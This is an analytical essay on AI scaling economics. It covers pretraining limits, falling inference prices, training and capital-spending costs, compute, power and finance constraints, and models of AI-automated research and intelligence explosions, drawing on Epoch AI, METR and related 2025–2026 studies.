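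The 2026 results refute the stronger claim that pretraining had reached its limit. A levelling-off curve fitted to OpenAI's losses at the end of 2025 would probably have put the floor a little below 0.89, and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is now well under that. The results also count against the version of the claim in Ge and colleagues' model, in which pretraining's contribution passed its inflection point in November 2024, because OpenAI's base models improved most in the second year after that date.

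It could still be true that pretraining had become too expensive to be the best use of the next dollar. We can't test this weaker claim with OpenAI's pretraining losses, because they don't show what the company spent. If GPT-6.2 Astra took many times the compute of GPT-5.2, the sceptics of 2024 were right about diminishing returns, and their only mistake was expecting developers to stop paying.

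## Is it also getting cheaper to run a model of a given quality?

A developer trains a model once but pays for computing every time someone uses it. Developers usually charge for this use, called inference, by the token. The price of inference can therefore fall at a different rate from the cost of training.

Researchers track the price of a given model quality by fixing a benchmark score and finding the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 33% on GPQA Diamond and cost about $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, 21 months later, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12 per million tokens, about 300 times less.

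### From 9-fold to 900-fold a year

In 2025, Epoch AI fitted trends to the price of reaching given scores on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year. Across all the benchmarks and scores, the annual decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold.

The slowest price decline, measured over a year and a half, is for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The fastest is for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, and is based on four models released within seven months. The price fell about 60-fold over those months, from $7.50 to $0.12. The yearly rate assumes that the price would have kept falling as fast for another five months, and Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines might not last.

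The choice of score matters too. GPQA Diamond has four answer choices per question, so GPT-4's 33% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and a cheap model can match it without being as good as GPT-4 at most other tasks.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges that the 2025 estimate isn't ideal evidence, because it didn't account for the longer answers of reasoning models and was probably unusually vulnerable to developers tuning their models to the benchmarks. The newsletter estimates that the cost falls very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year overall.

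Epoch AI's newest estimate, from Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), is slightly higher. Using five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, Roodman finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. According to him, the costs of electricity, computing, batteries and DNA sequencing never fell so fast.

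### How much of the fall comes from better methods?

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the effect of better methods on prices from the effects of cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. They took each model's token price at its cheapest provider from archived copies of the website Artificial Analysis from April 2024 to November 2025. They then multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used when Epoch AI tested it. This gives the price of running the whole benchmark, so a model that writes longer answers counts as more expensive. For GPQA Diamond, they had 138 prices for 93 models.

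They then fitted the equation

log(price) = β₀ + β₁·logit(score) + β₂·t

where logit(score) is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer and t is time in years. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price at a fixed score. On GPQA Diamond it was about −1.67, which means the price fell by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

The main estimates use only best-value models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The table gives the factor by which the price fell each year, with 90% intervals in brackets. Mock AIME is a set of competition mathematics problems.

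| Models included | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Best-value models | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) |
| Best-value open-weight models | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) |
| The same, hardware gains removed | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| All open-weight models, hardware gains removed | 0.85 (0.4–1.7) | 1.9 (1.0–3.6) |

The researchers also studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They estimated that the price of achieving a given score fell 4.7-fold a year, but they had so few models that the interval around this estimate includes rising prices.

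Any company with enough chips can offer an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. A falling price should therefore mostly reflect better technology. For the third row, Gundlach and colleagues divided by 1.43, their estimate of how much cheaper hardware became each year, which leaves a gain of about 3-fold a year from algorithmic progress. The gain would be almost the same, 3.1-fold on both benchmarks, using the newer estimate that chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year.

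The last row seriously qualifies the 3-fold figure. With every open-weight model included, the price of a fixed GPQA Diamond score fell more slowly than the price of hardware, leaving no decline to attribute to better methods. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were pursuing other goals, such as speed. That is plausible, but their filter also removes models that failed to improve on earlier ones. The 3-fold figure therefore describes the lowest prices available for a given score on these tests and is a poor guide to the typical new model.

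The inference estimate also looks very similar to the 2.8-fold yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed perplexity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the two estimates as agreeing, but they measure different things. If developers increase model size and training data in equal proportion, the number of parameters, and so the compute needed per token, grows only with the square root of training compute. A 2.8-fold fall in training compute would then reduce the compute per token by a factor of only 1.7. Better training after pretraining, shorter answers or more efficient software would have to account for the remaining factor of about 1.9.

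### Margins, imitation and tuning to the test

A price also includes the seller's profit. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among models scoring 40% to 60% on GPQA Diamond, the prices of proprietary models dropped suddenly without a matching drop in open-weight prices. They suspect competition forced the drop. Prices fell 2.5 times as fast on Mock AIME when the sample included proprietary models, but only 1.15 times as fast on GPQA Diamond, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

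The market in 2026 shows how far prices can diverge from costs. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reported in October that token prices had tumbled in recent months. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported in November that token prices and AI chip rental prices had moved in opposite directions during the year. If a chip costs more per hour and tokens sell for less, sellers must be getting more tokens out of each chip, earning less on each token, or both. The average token price can also fall because customers switch to cheaper models.

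Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, quickly makes old capabilities cheap. But somebody has to pay for the larger model first. Epoch AI also notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so a customer who swaps a large model for a small one with the same score may get worse results on unfamiliar work. Below some minimum size, distillation probably can't produce a capable general agent at all.

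Distillation may help explain why the price of reaching a high score falls faster than the price of reaching a low one. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price fell 31-fold per year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold per year for the lowest. The first model to reach a high score is rarely designed to be cheap, so developers have more inefficiency to remove.

The price of a class of product falls much more slowly than the price of a fixed score. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports a roughly 600-fold decline in token prices from 2020 to 2026, but finds that the price of economy models halves every 1.1 years (a 1.9-fold fall per year) and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years (1.6-fold). An economy model of 2026 is far better than one of 2023, so customers receive much of the saving as higher quality.

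### Price per token and cost per task

The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses. Reasoning models can write many thousands of tokens before answering. If the price per token falls tenfold and a model uses 30 times as many tokens, the task costs three times as much.

An index of token prices can also rise while the same result becomes much cheaper. Epoch AI compared two models that each scored about 27% on FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed around 43 million tokens to reach that score. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million on its low-effort setting. The total cost fell only threefold because each of GPT-5.2's tokens was nearly three times as expensive.

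The best models have become more expensive to run, because their larger size and longer answers have more than cancelled the savings. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. In an extreme case they cite from late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 on ARC-AGI at a high-effort setting.

Some of the progress on benchmarks therefore came from higher spending. Among best-value models, the odds of a right answer on GPQA Diamond rose about 3.7-fold a year. They rose only 2-fold with the cost of running the benchmark held constant, or about half as much on a logarithmic scale. On Mock AIME, the odds rose about 13-fold a year overall and 9-fold at constant cost, so higher spending accounted for much less of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues think reinforcement learning may be the reason,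 since it can improve mathematics and coding without directly making each answer more expensive.

Failed attempts also cost money. A July note from METR (2026) describes a measure called cost-of-pass, which divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. A $10 attempt that works half the time costs $20 per success, provided the user can tell which attempts worked. The note also points out that no fixed-score measure gives a price for a model that can't reach the score at any budget. It cites evidence that newer models' gains come mainly from tasks that were previously out of reach, and a falling price for old tasks doesn't capture those gains.

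### Were longer time horizons bought with more computing?

METR's time horizons leave out cost, because METR lets each model use enough tokens for its performance to level off. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord asked whether agents' cost per hour of human work was rising along with their horizons. If a model can do tasks that take a person two hours, at $20 each, its hourly cost is $10.

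METR had published a chart showing how several models' horizons grew with the money spent on each task. The curves rise steeply and then flatten. Ord used each curve to identify a "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and a saturation point, beyond which spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by less than 1%.

| Worker | Lowest hourly cost | Hourly cost near its longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
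| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | about $13 | $120 |
| o3 | $40 | $350 |
| Human engineer | $120 | about the same |

Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both points. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that METR's trend depends partly on an unsustainable increase in computing. He cautions that the chart covers few models and that METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newest models from those of o1, an expensive older one. Epoch AI objects that every model in the comparison was state of the art at release, so the analysis doesn't show how much the cost of reaching the same horizon falls later.

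A more damaging objection is that Ord's method overstates the hourly cost. He divided the spending limit per task by the horizon. But a model's horizon depends partly on its successes at tasks much longer than the horizon, and the limit has to be high enough to pay for those. By this method GPT-5 needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon of one to two hours, whereas its successful attempts at tasks of that length had a median cost of $1.29 in METR's data.

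A 2026 reanalysis of METR's data compared the cost of individual attempts with what a person would have charged for the same task. On tasks near each model's 50% horizon, successful attempts by recent frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as human work, and this share hadn't risen as horizons grew. Counting only successes makes the models look cheaper than they are, because they tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks. Including failures raised the figures for several reasoning models, but there was still no upward trend.

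The same analysis recalculated the horizons, counting an attempt as a failure if it cost more than a set share of the human price. Even with the limit at 1/32 of the human price, the horizon since 2024 doubled about every three months, as it did with no limit. This is the best available test of Ord's concern, and it suggests that agents were not becoming more expensive relative to people on METR's tasks.

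However, longer horizons took more computing per task. If people cost $120 an hour and agents cost 3% of that, an agent costs $3.60 for a one-hour task and $97 for a 27-hour task. The spending limits in the reanalysis grew with the length of the task, so it doesn't show how fast horizons would have risen on a fixed budget of a few dollars. Part of the increase in task length came from more computing, but developers don't seem to have paid more for each hour of human work replaced.

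Agents look less economical when a task has no fixed end point. In July 2026, METR had agents try to speed up the NanoGPT training run, starting from the March record. It estimated the budget above which hiring people would achieve more, which ranged from $0 to $3,000 for the models tested. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no real improvements, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found several before their progress slowed. In most runs, 70% to 90% of the money went on chips for experiments, so free tokens would have cut the bill for those runs by less than a third.

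## Why does spending rise while a fixed quality gets cheaper?

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest more than $720 billion in 2026 as they build data centres for AI, nearly three times what they invested two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). If training a model of fixed quality gets four times cheaper every year, as Ho and colleagues' estimate implies after allowing for cheaper chips, the cost of matching a 2024 model fell 16-fold over those two years.

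### What the largest companies spend

Capital expenditure is spending on assets that last for years. Google, for example, expects to use its servers for about six years and its data centres for seven to 40. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the companies' forecasts for 2026.

| Company | Forecast in January | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
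| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Estimates of 2025 spending vary with what they include. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) cites a Bloomberg total of $359 billion for the same four companies, up from $31 billion a decade earlier. That is an average increase of about 28% a year. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* also includes Oracle and certain leases, for a total of nearly $500 billion. It finds that spending has grown 70% a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a rate that roughly triples spending in two years.

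The companies have described their 2027 spending plans without giving figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' combined spending will probably reach a trillion dollars. S&P Global Ratings expects more than $1.3 trillion by 2027 from six companies, the four plus Oracle and SpaceX, as reported in Jiemian News' *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026).

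These totals are a poor guide to the cost of the next model, because most of the computing power goes to other uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including the compute for answering users' requests. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, and systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

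### What a frontier training run costs

The cost of a single training run is a better guide. Researchers usually count only the share of a chip cluster's cost that falls within the training period. By this method, Google's translation system GNMT cost about $200,000 to train in 2016, while the most advanced models in Epoch AI's older dataset cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Costs in that dataset grew 2.4-fold a year, and about half of the money went on the main processors.

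More recent data from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, show training costs growing faster, at 3.5-fold a year. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. The two rates are consistent because chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year, and five divided by 1.49 is about 3.4. The compute trend is less certain for the newest models because developers have disclosed little about them since early 2025.

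### Old and new models on one price list

Suppose a training run costs $100 million today, and better methods and chips cut the cost of any given result by three-quarters each year. The table shows the cost in later years of the same result and of results that need 10, 100 and 1,000 times as much effective compute.

| Effective compute needed | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
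|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today's run | $100 million | $25 million | $6.3 million | $1.6 million |
| 10 times | $1 billion | $250 million | $63 million | $16 million |
| 100 times | $10 billion | $2.5 billion | $625 million | $156 million |
| 1,000 times | $100 billion | $25 billion | $6.3 billion | $1.6 billion |

The cost falls along every row, but a developer who wants the best model each year has to move down a row each year. That developer pays $100 million, then $250 million, $625 million and $1.6 billion, so its spending grows 2.5-fold a year. After three years, the newest model costs a thousand times as much as a new model that only matches the first one. If spending grew 3.5-fold a year, Epoch AI's figure for the current rate, the newest run would cost $4.3 billion after three years.

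The round numbers in this example are close to published estimates. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), multiplies yearly gains of about 1.5-fold from chips, 2.5-fold from investment and 3-fold from methods. The product is a little over 11, which the report rounds down to tenfold growth in effective compute each year. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about two-fifths of this growth.

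Falling costs can also raise total spending, because people use more of a service when it gets cheaper. In computer security, for example, both attackers and defenders would have reason to use far more AI. In its latest quarterly results, Meta said it expects the cost of running Muse, its personal agent, to fall more than tenfold within a year, but it also raised the bottom of its spending forecast by $5 billion. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if costs fell fourfold a year, a workload that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years. They add that the saving could be smaller where customers need the newest models.

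### How fast returns diminish

The scaling law shows why moving down a row costs so much. With an exponent of α, halving the removable part of the loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute. The next table compares three exponents. The first illustrates a very shallow law, the second was measured by Gundlach and colleagues for small modern transformers, and the third comes from earlier examples.

| Exponent α | Cut in removable loss from ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve it | Time to halve it at tenfold growth a year |
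|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | about 1,000,000 times | 6 years |
| 0.093 | 19% | about 1,700 times | 3.2 years |
| 0.15 | 29% | about 100 times | 2 years |

With an exponent of 0.05, a developer needs a million times the effective compute to halve the removable loss. If better methods and chips together multiply effective compute by four each year, they provide a factor of about 4,100 over six years, and spending has to grow 244-fold to make up the rest. A run that costs $100 million at the start would cost about $24 billion at the end.

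The formula has no date or budget at which progress stops. As long as inputs grow exponentially, the removable loss keeps shrinking by the same percentage each year, and if the inputs level off, so does the loss. Limits on money or electricity could therefore slow capability gains even if the scaling law continues to hold.

A developer who stopped increasing the budget would still make progress. Effective compute would grow fourfold a year instead of tenfold, so the removable loss would fall by 6.7% a year instead of 11%, about 60% of the previous pace. This assumes methods would keep improving just as fast on a flat budget, which is disputed.

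### Is rising spending an engine or a warning?

People who expect exponential growth think spending drives it, because a better model earns more revenue, which pays for more compute to build the next model. Anthropic's accounts fit this description. Its annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, from $9 billion to $30 billion, according to Epoch AI. In the second quarter, it spent $5.6 billion on compute and took in $11.6 billion of revenue, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

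Others take the same spending as a sign that each improvement is getting more expensive. Kebande (2026), in *The End of AI Exponentiation*, argues that finite text, rising costs, energy demand and inflated valuations are already hindering progress. Kebande doesn't measure these effects, so the essay is more useful as a list of possible obstacles than as evidence that growth is slowing. But the scaling law supports the essay's basic point, because returns on compute, measured by loss, have always diminished.

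Whether that makes progress slow depends on how much more useful a model becomes as its loss falls. Genewein and colleagues think the truth could be anywhere between two extremes. At one extreme, capability grows by a fixed amount each time effective compute multiplies by a given factor, so exponential growth in effective compute produces linear progress. At the other, capability is proportional to effective compute, so it also grows exponentially.

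*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) found that the time horizons of OpenAI's models grew at nearly the same rate as the compute OpenAI used for research and training from 2018 to 2025. Ten times the compute went with roughly ten times the task length. Better methods account for part of that gain, so compute alone wouldn't have produced all of it.

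The ECI is another way to check for shrinking returns. Epoch AI finds that the frontier score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. If training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, each tenfold increase came with a gain of about 9 points at the slower rate and about 20 at the faster one. This is evidence against a steady decline in returns, but the calculation ignores the much larger amount of compute that reasoning models use when they answer.

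Revenue is more informative than total spending, because a company whose models bring in more money as they improve can afford to use more compute for each further reduction in loss (prediction error). Anthropic earned about two dollars for each dollar it spent on compute, but that ratio mixes income from existing models with the cost of developing future ones, so it can't show whether the next training run will earn back its cost.

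### Power, chips and construction

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Four more years of tripling would take OpenAI to about 154 gigawatts. A gigawatt can power roughly a million American homes, so that would be enough for roughly every home in the United States. OpenAI itself expects slower growth, with capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. Reaching 12 gigawatts by the end of that year would mean growing 2.5-fold a year.

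Chips may become the tighter constraint. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI still increased its compute about fourfold a year by taking a larger share of the world's supply. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025.

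In an example from Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world's supply triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can't grow faster than total supply. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. Just doubling each year would take it from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, almost 8% of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

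A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so a company that wants one in early 2029 needs to start around the beginning of 2027. The largest known site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. If nothing larger exists by then, the computing power of the largest site will have grown about 2.2-fold a year, far more slowly than training compute has been growing. Developers can use more computing power than one site provides by spreading a training run across several.

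These limits already affect the companies' plans. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was worried about power, chip manufacturing and the time it takes to turn investment into working data centres. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late. Its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Spending can therefore fall because companies can't get the capacity they want to buy.

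Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Developers can't keep extending runs, because by the time a very long run finishes, a competitor who started later with better chips and methods may have a better model. Epoch AI says compute growth could slow after 2027 when runs stop getting longer. If that third is measured on a logarithmic scale, compute that grew fivefold would have grown about 2.9-fold without longer runs. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

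### Text to train on

If developers increase model size and data in equal proportion, the amount of training text has to grow with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold each year, developers need about 2.2 times as much text after one year and 11 times as much after three. Kebande warns that models may get worse if each generation trains on the previous one's output.

Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past this limit fairly smoothly by training models on data from their own interactions with simulations and the real world. Reinforcement learning already works partly like this, at least where a computer can check the result. Neither source gives a date for when text would run out. The recent drop in OpenAI's pretraining loss suggests that a shortage of data had not stopped frontier models from improving as of November 2026.

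### The cash to pay for it

Finance is the limit projected to arrive soonest. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle from 2023 to early 2026. The cash their businesses generated grew by about 23% a year, and their capital spending grew by about 70%. On those trends, capital spending would overtake that cash around the third quarter of 2026.

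The results for that quarter were close to the projection. Fitzgerald found that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had $62 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) over the previous 12 months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the quarter itself, free cash flow was negative at all of them except Microsoft. The trends had put the crossover around early 2027 for Google and around the third quarter of 2027 for Meta, so both came early. One quarter is weak evidence, though, and Google's included a European fine and payments for inventory.

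A company with negative cash flow can keep building by borrowing, selling shares or spending its reserves. S&P expects the six companies it studied to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029, so lenders and shareholders would have to be patient for several years. Investors have become less forgiving. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results, according to Chittum, although weak growth in search advertising also contributed.

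Long-term spending commitments make a sudden stop in spending less likely, but they would make a bad outcome more expensive. By the end of September, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Anthropic has committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on computing and infrastructure, about 12 times its annualized second-quarter revenue, though some of the contracts run for up to 20 years. Anthropic can meet these commitments if its revenue keeps multiplying, but it would be in serious trouble if revenue stopped growing.

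If lenders became unwilling to fund faster growth, capital spending could grow only as fast as the cash these businesses generate, which is 23% a year. With chips delivering 49% more computing power per dollar each year, the amount of new computing power would then grow about 1.8-fold a year. At the present 70% growth in spending, it grows 2.5-fold, which matches the growth in chip sales that Epoch AI measures. That would slow the growth of new computing power by about a third on a logarithmic scale.

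### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill and colleagues have worked out the consequences for time horizons. Their model starts with two equations:

Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the methods, so A·C is effective compute. Here E is the compute researchers use in experiments, not the floor on loss. In the second equation, progress in methods depends on E, while β accounts for ideas getting harder to find and λ sets how much extra experiments help. When E grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A soon settles at λ/β times that rate.

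Slower growth in compute therefore slows the growth of the time horizon in two ways. Training runs grow more slowly, and so does the supply of experiments that lead to better methods. If horizon and compute have both grown at constant rates, and training and experiments keep the same shares of compute, the model implies that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's, so halving compute's growth rate would double the horizon's doubling time.

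Two straight lines on a logarithmic chart don't show that one trend causes the other. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked at two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same methods but different amounts of compute. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with a similar slope in each family. A single slope accounted for 91% of the remaining variation, and 95% after a correction for large models trained on too little data. The trend showed some signs of flattening among the largest models. The researchers call this evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

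They then applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years. Longer and more reliable horizons are delayed more because more of the progress toward them would have to happen after compute growth slows.

The effect of a spending slowdown depends heavily on how much new methods rely on experiments. Suppose spending stopped growing, so that only better chips added compute. At Genewein and colleagues' rates, effective compute would still grow at about 60% of its former rate on a logarithmic scale if methods kept improving threefold a year. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, methods would slow in proportion to compute, and the overall rate would drop to about 30% of its former level. The actual figure may be in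 between, since methods depend on researchers' ideas as well as computing time. Whitfill and colleagues show that their result still holds if growth in the number of researchers slows along with compute, but the slowdown would be milder if the workforce kept growing. They also leave out the possibility that AI does so much of the research that computing power stops being the bottleneck.

Events since November 2025 have made the study's dates less plausible. The horizon's doubling time has fallen well below the study's assumption of seven months, although Epoch AI still puts growth in training compute at a constant fivefold a year. In the study's model, the horizon can't grow faster unless compute does. Reinforcement learning may explain the difference, either through a one-off jump or through a larger gain from each unit of compute. METR measured a 27-hour horizon in November 2026, which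 is about 2.6 doublings short of a one-month horizon. Even at one doubling every 14 months, half the speed of the old trend, those doublings would take about three years, so 2033 now looks late for tasks with checkable answers. The study's prediction of how a slowdown would affect the growth rate could still be right.

A slowdown in spending would take time to affect the models, because companies can keep using the chips they already have. Suppose the compute added each year has been growing 2.5-fold annually and spending then goes flat, while chips keep improving by 49% a year and none wear out. The total stock of compute would still grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third. So Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" around 2029, even if frontier developers have no room left to grow by then.

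## Could AI that does AI research keep the curve from flattening?

Whitfill and colleagues' forecast of slower progress leaves out the possibility that AI takes over much of the research. Each better model would then add to the research effort behind the next one, and progress might keep its pace or speed up even after growth in computing power slowed. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which AI systems able to do all AI research would keep finding better training methods, data and model designs. Capability could then rise dramatically within months without any more chips.

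### How the loop works

Suppose AI does all of a company's research on a fixed number of chips. When it doubles the efficiency of the software, the same chips can do twice as much research. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further doubling takes more work than the last. The returns parameter, r, shows which effect is stronger. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles.

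With an r of 0.8, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/0.8), or about 2.4, times as much research as the one before. The AI workforce has only doubled, so the next doubling takes 19% longer. With an r of 1.2, the next doubling takes 1.8 times as much research, and twice the workforce finishes it in 11% less time. With an r of exactly 1, the research needed and the workforce both double, so every doubling takes the same time. The table shows how long successive doublings take if the first one takes a year.

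| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 24 months | 57 months | slower than exponential |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | exponential |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 7.6 months | 4.2 months | hyperbolic |
| 2 | 12 months | 3 months | 16 days | hyperbolic |

An r below 1 implies a slowdown only if compute stays fixed, and even then it doesn't imply a ceiling. If compute grows at a constant rate, efficiency in this simple model settles into exponential growth at r/(1 − r) times that rate, or four times for an r of 0.8. AI that does research could therefore sustain exponential growth even if r is too low for an explosion.

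### Estimating r

Analysts estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and that research effort, based on staff numbers at AI developers, grows about 2.4-fold. Dividing these rates on a logarithmic scale gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Central estimates from other work range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Eth and Davidson also conclude that efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort.

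At that rate of staff growth, r is 1 if the compute needed for a fixed result halves about every ten months. Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time gives an r of 1.2, while the 13 months that Patel and Han measured gives 0.74. These values are rough because staff numbers may have grown more slowly in the earlier years each study covers, which would make r higher. Still, r depends heavily on the disputed cost trend. In simulations for the 2026 paper, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs together.

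The paper adds a second condition, which is that AI must take over new kinds of research task quickly enough. Otherwise, the tasks that only people can do will hold up the rest, because many copies of a weak researcher can't necessarily replace a strong one. The paper's example is that no number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

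Using METR's time horizons to estimate how fast this is happening, the paper arrives at a central estimate of 3.45 for the second condition, where anything above 1 is enough. By the same formula, the condition would still hold if the horizon doubled every 15 months instead of every 131 days. OpenAI's figures for its own agents give a doubling time of about five months at 50% success, which is short enough, but at least a year and a half at 80%, which is too long. Whether the condition holds may therefore depend on how reliable an AI researcher has to be.

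Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. The paper warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are noisy and historical. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments and training runs need.

### An explosion can still be an S-curve

Ord uses r for a different quantity, the exponent in dA/dt = kA^r, where A is capability. The threshold is again 1, and above it the curve is a hyperbola. Adding a small limiting term turns a hyperbola into an S-curve, just as it does with an exponential.

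A strong feedback loop would bring capability to its ceiling sooner, and the ceiling would be even harder to foresee from data collected during the climb than it is with an ordinary logistic. For example, the hyperbola y = 1/(1 − t/12), with t in years, diverges in year twelve. If its growth rate is multiplied by 1 − y/1000, the new curve takes 10.8 years to rise from 1 to 10, another 1.1 years to reach 100, and a little over two months more to reach 990, then levels off just below 1,000. Until shortly before the end, it is almost indistinguishable from the hyperbola.

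Ord also argues that most models neglect the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop. In Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, AI does the work of making chips faster, so each doubling in speed halves the time to the next. Doublings would take two years, then one, then six months, and infinitely many would fit into four years. Real chip factories can't respond that fast. If the generation time has any minimum, infinite growth by a finite date is impossible, however much each generation gains, though growth can still be faster than exponential.

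For software, the obvious minimum time is the months a large training run takes. Eth and Davidson point out that better methods can shorten training runs and make experiments cheaper. Ord expects these savings to run out eventually, which would end the most explosive phase.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether the loop is already speeding up progress. Between August and October, METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR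 wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out.

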